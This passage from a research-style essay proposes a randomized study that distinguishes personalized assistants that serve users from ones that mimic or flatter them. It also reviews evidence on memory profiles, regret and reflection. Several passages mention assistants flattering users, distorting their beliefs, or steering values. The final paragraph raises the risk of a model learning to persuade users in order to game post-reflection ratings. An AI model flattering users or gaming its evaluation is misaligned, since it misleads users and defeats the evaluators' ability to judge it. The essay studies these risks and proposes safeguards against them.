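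An entry can also be accurate when ChatGPT saves it but become misleading later. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which ChatGPT turned a question about passing symptoms into a lasting description of the user, such as a "persistent dry cough". Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories, and ChatGPT's upgraded background process may make different errors.

### What a profile reveals about the target

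Dash and colleagues' category of desires covers preferences and wishes as well as aspirations and goals, so "Ruth prefers finished drafts" would count as a desire just as "Ruth wants to learn to write" would. All those stored desires therefore don't necessarily show that ChatGPT is trying to serve what people want on reflection.

In the Nirvana entry, ChatGPT recorded a request for similar bands as a liking for Nirvana. It was probably right, since few people ask for bands that resemble one they dislike. The same inference turns Ruth's fifty requests for drafts into "prefers finished drafts" and leaves out that she was tired. Once that entry is in her profile, it looks just like something she said about herself, but a model that follows it is following her past behaviour.

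Omissions are easier to interpret. The assistant can't take Ruth's wish to learn into account unless the wish is in her profile or a chat it can search, and even then it may ignore it. ChatGPT now has a memory sources feature that shows the stored information behind a personalized answer and lets users edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Ruth could use it to check whether her wish was used in Monday's draft. To find out what difference the wish made, she would have to delete the entry and ask again in a new chat.

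### What logs leave out

Even a complete record of Ruth's chats wouldn't show what she would have done without the assistant. A company could compare users with memory on and users with it off, but the two groups chose their settings and probably differ in other ways. People who worry about privacy may switch memory off and also take an assistant's advice less readily. If they later regretted less, memory might not be the reason. Sharma and colleagues didn't separate personalized conversations from others, so their study can't show whether personalization raised or lowered the rates. They suggest that a model that remembers a user's values might distort those values less.

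Most of the consequences also happen outside the conversation. Ruth sends the appeal on Friday, and the foundation replies in March. If it turns her down, she may never tell the assistant. Someone who sends a disastrous message to a partner may not return to the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low. Users who get fed up and leave stop producing data, so the logs come increasingly from the people who stayed.

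### Signals that would carry more weight

How much a signal tells us depends on how much more often it appears when an assistant is only mimicking its user than when it is serving them:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{mimicry})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{service})}$$

A weight of 1 means the signal can't separate the two. Suppose an assistant that imitates its user gets a thumbs-up in 84% of rated conversations, and one that serves its user gets it in 80%. The weight is 84/80, or 1.05, so a thumbs-up is very weak evidence. Now suppose 6% of the first assistant's users later express regret, compared with 2% of the second's. Regret has a weight of 3, but the absence of regret has a weight of 94/98, or about 0.96, so it is very weak evidence of service. These numbers are invented, but the absence of any signal that is rare for both assistants will have a weight close to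 1.

Regret is informative because it comes after the user has seen some of the results. In the cases Sharma and colleagues found, people had sent messages that Claude wrote and then said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But regret can also follow good advice, since a kind and well-judged message may still get a cruel reply. It also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and the people with false beliefs mostly didn't notice.

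Personalization could also suppress users' regret without improving the help they get. Some users complained "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. If an assistant imitated Ruth's style perfectly, she would have less reason to say this about an angry message, but sending it would be just as bad an idea. Researchers would learn more by asking whether she was right to send the message than by asking whether it sounded like her.

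A corrected memory gives more specific evidence. ChatGPT's memory summary lets people choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" for individual entries, according to The Decoder. If Ruth changes her job title, she has only fixed a fact. If she changes "prefers finished drafts" to "asks for drafts when she's tired", she has told the company that it mistook a habit for a preference. A count of corrections would mix the two, so someone would have to sort them by what changed. "Don't mention this again" is harder to interpret, because a person may hide an accurate entry that embarrasses them. Ruth might hide the entry about her wish to learn because the reminders annoy her. People may also leave an entry uncorrected because they haven't read it.

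Users who switch personalization off go to a little effort and lose some convenience, so their choice is better evidence of dissatisfaction than a thumbs-down. It is weaker evidence of mimicry, because people also switch it off for privacy or because they share an account. The most useful evidence would come from someone who tries the assistant with and without personalization for a while and then chooses. ChatGPT has separate switches for saved memories and past chats, and someone who keeps saved memories on but turns off past chats may be objecting to what the assistant picks up from their history rather than to personalization itself.

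Researchers who rely on donated data may not be able to tell which users turned memory off. In Zaman and Hoque's sample, 291 of the 1,057 users had no memory entries. The researchers suggested that some of them had switched the feature off, but didn't know who, when, or after what kind of answer.

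## How to design a study that could tell service from mimicry

Researchers who run their own study can collect information that logs leave out. They can ask people about their aims before the assistant can change those aims, randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant, and find out months later how things went. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have so far used mostly in separate studies.

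Suppose they recruit people who, like Ruth, have used an assistant for about a year and will share their chat history.

| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before the start | Share their history, state their aims, name an outcome they care about and sort likely requests |
| Day 1 | Choose between answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Weeks 1 to 8 | Use one version, assigned at random, without knowing which |
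| Week 8 | Do a task without the assistant, then reflect on the help they had |
| Month 6 | Report what happened and whether they have regrets |

### Five versions of one assistant

All five versions use the same underlying model. One is the generic baseline, and another is a pooled version tuned on many people's ratings. The other three each add a profile to the pooled version. The first uses the user's own profile, built from their chats, the second uses a swapped profile from someone else, and the third uses a profile built from what the user says they are aiming for. The profiles have the same length, format and accompanying instructions, because in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the instructions to personalize may have put people off on their own.

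| Own profile compared with | Rival explanation the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Generic baseline | The user would have liked any competent answer. |
| Pooled tuning | The model gives answers that most people like. |
| Swapped profile | Any similar person's profile would have worked as well. |
| Stated-aims profile | The model follows the user's habits and neglects their aims. |

Researchers could use the "intent layer" that *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) describes for the stated-aims profile. It holds stable facts as well as temporary goals, exclusions, trade-offs and limits on what the system may do. In hers, Ruth might say that she wants to learn to write, but doesn't want coaching on anything due the next morning or for the assistant to bring up her illness.

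### Whose profile to swap in

Replacing the user's profile with a random stranger's is the obvious swap, and it can badly mislead, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They then changed the history and kept the question the same.

| History the model received | Accuracy |
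|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| The history of a similar user | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing the user's history with a random one lowered the score by 10.1 points, but using the user's own history scored only 2.3 points higher than a model that had learned to work without one. A random history did much worse than none because it was usually about other subjects, so the 10.1-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks that the model was using personal information. If Ruth's assistant were given a software developer's profile, it would probably write a worse funding appeal, but that would be little evidence of how well it was personalized to Ruth.

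The swapped profile should therefore come from someone who makes similar requests, such as another charity worker. But if researchers match too closely, they may pick someone who also shares Ruth's preferences, and the comparison would hide a real benefit. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by matching records on task, subject, relevance and length, but not on what the user did. Ruth's counterpart would also write funding appeals, but might ask for comments where Ruth asks for drafts.

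The accuracy figures suggest two more precautions. If the developers train the model to use profiles, they should train the pooled version separately, without profiles. Removing the history only at test time would have raised the apparent gain from 2.3 points to 4.8. The study should also exclude anyone whose data was used to train the model. Romanova and colleagues found that the advantage of using a person's own history rather than a similar user's was 3.2 points for people in the training data but 0.65 for new people, and the true advantage for new people could easily be zero.

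Sorting news is very different from giving advice, so the result may not apply to advice. In *PRIME* (2025), performance fell even when the replacement profile came from the most similar user available.

Details in a swapped profile, such as a town where Ruth has never lived, can also reveal the swap. Researchers would have to remove these details from both the swapped profiles and people's own. That would make the own-profile version a little less useful, so the study would tend to underestimate its benefit. Allergies and other facts that matter for safety should stay in all five versions.

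### Finding divergence cases in advance

Researchers have to choose the divergence cases before they see any answers. Otherwise they could pick the cases that suit their conclusion.

Ruth would go through about 40 likely requests, such as a funding appeal or a reply to a complaint. For each, she would say what kind of help she would probably take in the moment and what kind she would want herself to take. If the two answers differ, the request is a divergence case for her. She would repeat the exercise a week later, and researchers would keep only the cases where the same difference appears both times. With a single round, they would include many careless answers, which look just like conflicts between habit and ideal.

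Khambatta and colleagues' results suggest how common such cases are. The two recommendations differed for 2,504 of roughly 4,325 people (58%) in their experiment on actual and ideal preferences, and for 448 of 898 (50%) in their training data. The share may be lower for ordinary requests, because they picked the ten articles for producing large gaps. But each of their participants had only one chance to produce a divergence, while someone who sorts 40 requests has many.

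Some divergence cases should be the opposite of Ruth's. For example, a colleague who rewrites every email six times may wish he could just send the first draft. If every case were like Ruth's, an assistant that coached everybody would pass the test without knowing anything about them. The set also needs ordinary requests, where habit and ideal agree, to catch an assistant that interferes when somebody only wants a recipe.

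Ruth can't report a conflict she hasn't noticed, and she may not realize that she leaves the request for money too late. With her permission, an experienced fundraiser could read some of her old appeals and add a few such cases. Her later judgement would show whether she agrees that the habit was a problem.

### What to measure

**Blind choice** comes first because it is the easiest part to spoil. On day 1, Ruth sees pairs of answers to her own requests, in random order and of similar length, since length explained much of the tuned models' lead in PRISM-X. Before reading them, she says how useful she expects a draft or a coaching session to be and how sure she is. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) records answers to these two questions about films people hadn't seen. The answers can distinguish someone who avoids a film because they know they dislike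 the genre from someone who has no idea what it would be like. Ruth may likewise turn down coaching because she tried it and hated it, or because she has never tried it. Many MovieLens users ignored the questions, and those who answered weren't typical, so this study would require everyone to answer.

In an experiment on shopping platforms, Schleef (2026) measured people's preferences before any algorithm had influenced them. People then chose options with a higher expected value to them when the algorithm served only the user than when it was biased.

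**Factual accuracy** covers claims about both the world and the user. Experts who don't know which version wrote an answer check its claims about the world. Some requests contain a planted mistake, such as a wrong rule about tax relief, to test whether the assistant corrects it. For claims about the user, the study can use the method from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), in which a judge lists every such claim in an answer and checks it against what the user has revealed. One of the paper's test requests asks the model to describe the user's home, which encourages it to make up details.

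**The outcome the user named** is the closest measure of whether the help worked. Ruth might write at the start, "I want to be able to write an appeal that my manager would send without changes." In week 8, she writes one without the assistant, and two fundraisers score it without knowing which version of the assistant she had used. People may change their goals during the study, possibly because of the assistant, so researchers should score the results against the original goal as well as any new one.

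**Judgement after consequences** requires a delay between the conversation and the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much difference the delay can make. They gave 200 people a shopping task with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and one of two chatbots that had information on which products met it. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

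| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A blind comparison of only the first row would have revealed no problem. The purchases were imaginary and each had a clear right answer, so real requests will rarely show such a sharp contrast. Measuring mood only during conversations can mislead in the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt about 2.5 points better during conversations with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones, but their wellbeing did not benefit later.

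Medical researchers measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, a set of five statements scored from 0 to 100. One statement is that the person would make the same choice again. A score above 25 usually counts as important regret. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* surveyed 1,373 people in Canada about their hardest treatment decision. The average score was 28.8, and half scored above 25. Hard decisions leave regret no matter who gave the advice, so the score is useful only for comparing the five versions.

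The timing of the regret measure matters too. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* recommends separating immediate from delayed regret. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an older experiment in which people chose between jobs. After four minutes they leaned towards the job they had rejected, after fifteen they favoured the one they had chosen, and after ninety both effects had gone. A researcher could have found regret, satisfaction or neither, depending on when they measured. Measuring at week 8 and month 6 avoids these quick swings. Random assignment also helps, because people have less need to justify an assistant they didn't choose.

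### Reflection that doesn't steer

In week 8, Ruth sees a record of how she used the assistant and learns how drafts and coaching affected people in a pilot study. She then works through an exercise, which is the most delicate part of the design, and says which kind of help she wants from now on.

The best evidence for structured reflection comes from medicine. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them. The methods reduced choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points. In the most effective kind, people weight what matters to them, and the method calculates which option fits those weights. Suppose Ruth gives saving time a weight of 6 and learning a weight of 4. She scores drafts 9 for time and 1 for learning, and coaching 3 and 8. Drafts get $6 \times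 9 + 4 \times 1 = 58$ and coaching gets $6 \times 3 + 4 \times 8 = 50$, so drafts score higher, whatever she said a year ago. Part of this method's success may be built in, since it tells people which choice matches the weights they have just given.

In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found that a values clarification exercise brought patients' choices closer to their values without making them feel surer of those values. Ruth may feel no clearer even if the exercise helped her, so asking her whether it did would be a poor check. It is better to test whether she remembers the facts and has realistic expectations, which *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* counts as parts of a good decision.

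Some kinds of reflection make choices worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let 43 students pick a poster to keep. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Of the students who gave no reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons; the rest took humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope. When the researchers phoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, and that their original taste later returns. The study is small, and taste in posters is unusually hard to explain, but it is still a good reason to show Ruth consequences and ask what she wants without making her defend her answer.

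A chatbot would be a convenient guide for the reflection exercise, but it could influence people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans advised strangers on dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, those who used a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests and less to their relations with others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had almost vanished by the next task, but it was larger than the 0.30 that this study aims to detect, so a chatbot-led exercise could obscure the result. In *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary reflection chatbot also moved people towards the same analytical language, including those who had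 begun by writing mostly about feelings.

Fixed written questions are safer, but they can also steer people, and a control can show by how much. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares a neutral AI partner, written questions and an unrelated seven-minute video. In the study proposed here, half the people in each arm would answer written questions and half would watch the video before giving their judgement. If the own-profile version leads after the video and the stated-aims version leads after the questions, the result depends on the exercise, and researchers would have to show that the questions changed people's judgement by informing them. Half the participants should also see drafts described before coaching, and half after.

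Questions about regret can also bias the comparison. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, people who had to imagine regretting a choice before making it were later more satisfied with what they chose. If researchers asked participants to do this in only one arm, they would create a difference in satisfaction that had nothing to do with the assistant.

### How many people the study needs

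For a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

$z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With $d = 0.30$, this gives $2 \times 3.24^2 / 0.09$, or about 234. The remaining rows add one complication at a time.

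| Requirement | People per arm | Five arms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect $d = 0.30$ with 90% power at the 5% level | 234 | 1,170 |
| Only 58% have a divergence case | 403 | 2,015 |
| Four comparisons, each tested at 1.25% | 548 | 2,740 |
| 20% drop out | 685 | 3,425 |
| 63% drop out instead of 20% | 1,477 | 7,385 |

The stricter significance level in the third row keeps the chance of any false alarm among the four comparisons below 5% and raises $z_{\text{sig}}$ to 2.50. It allows for one main measure per comparison, which should be the outcome the user named. Testing all five measures in every comparison would require twenty tests and about 30% more people. With 685 people per arm, the study has a 90% chance of detecting each real difference, but the chance of detecting all four could be as low as 60%.

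The last row is what happened in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), where 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year later. A larger sample can't remove the bias if unhappy users are the ones who leave. The paper used a statistical correction for who stayed, which depends on assumptions about why people leave. Paying participants well for the final survey is probably a better investment.

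Unreliable measures increase the required sample size further. If people's answers a week apart correlate at $r$, a true difference of $d$ appears as $d\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.7$, a true difference of 0.30 looks like 0.25, and the 234 participants in the first row become 334. Asking each question twice and averaging the answers reduces this to 284. Repeating questions also shows how consistent people are with themselves, which limits how well any method can predict their choices.

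The effect may be smaller than 0.30. The personalized tutor's gain was 0.15, and detecting an effect that small would take four times as many people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a wellbeing app reduced loneliness and increased students' sense of belonging, with standardized coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04. Those effects are very small, though the coefficients aren't on the same scale as $d$.

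### Reading the results

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| The own-profile version beats the pooled and swapped ones on divergence cases, keeps its lead after reflection and consequences, and improves the named outcome. | Service |
| It wins the blind choice but loses its lead after reflection, and the stated-aims version does better on the named outcome. | Mimicry |
| It wins the blind choice but lets more planted mistakes pass, and its users report more regret later. | Flattery |
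| The pooled, swapped and own-profile versions all beat the generic one by about the same amount. | Generic quality |
| All five come out level, with narrow margins of error. | No effect large enough for the study to detect |
| The own-profile version wins the blind choice and people still endorse it after six months, but they do worse on the named outcome and more of them have dropped the goal. | Ambiguous |

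In the ambiguous case, Ruth can no longer write an appeal and no longer minds. Because versions were assigned at random, researchers can tell whether the own-profile version made people more likely to give up their goals. They can't tell whether it freed Ruth from an ambition she had never much cared about or weakened one that mattered to her. The outcome is a failure if judged by her wishes at the start, but not by her wishes now.

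A model can also serve some users well and only mimic others, and an average would hide this. Identifying which users it serves well takes many requests per person. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles for each user and concluded that their estimates for individuals were mostly noise.

### Cost, privacy and withheld help

Researchers can screen people for divergence cases before assigning them, so only about 2,000 of the 3,425 recruits would use an assistant for the full eight weeks. At $20 an hour, the rate in the five-day trial, paying every recruit for an hour of screening and those who continue for six more hours would cost about $307,000, not counting experts and computing. Keeping only the pooled, swapped and own-profile versions would reduce this to roughly $160,000. But without the stated-aims version, researchers would find it much harder to distinguish a model that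 follows habits from one that serves aims.

A year of chats is highly private, and it includes information about people who never agreed to take part, such as Ruth's colleagues. Tarvirdians and colleagues ran their models on their own servers so that no outside company saw participants' reflections, and this study could do the same. The swapped profile is harder to handle because it could reveal one participant's life to another. Romanova and colleagues built some of their replacement histories by combining records from about six people each. That would make any one donor harder to recognize, but the combined history may not read like a real person's.

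Random assignment also takes away personalization that some people rely on and gives others a profile that is wrong for them. Participants should know about both possibilities beforehand and be able to leave at any time. Requests about health emergencies or legal deadlines should go to their usual assistant. But taking help away is not always harmful. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that went much further and blocked participants' access to 36 AI services, with the effects stated in its title.

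Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings made satisfaction climb steadily while the value of what users bought fell below zero. If companies trained assistants on the answers people give after reflection, a model could learn to spend the eight weeks persuading Ruth that she will be glad of its help. Liang and colleagues address this by having a separate simulation produce the outcome, so that the assistant isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. Evaluators could also keep some measures and divergence cases out of training. The appeal that Ruth writes with the assistant switched off is one of the hardest measures to fake, although a company that trained on it could still produce an assistant that coaches her for the test.
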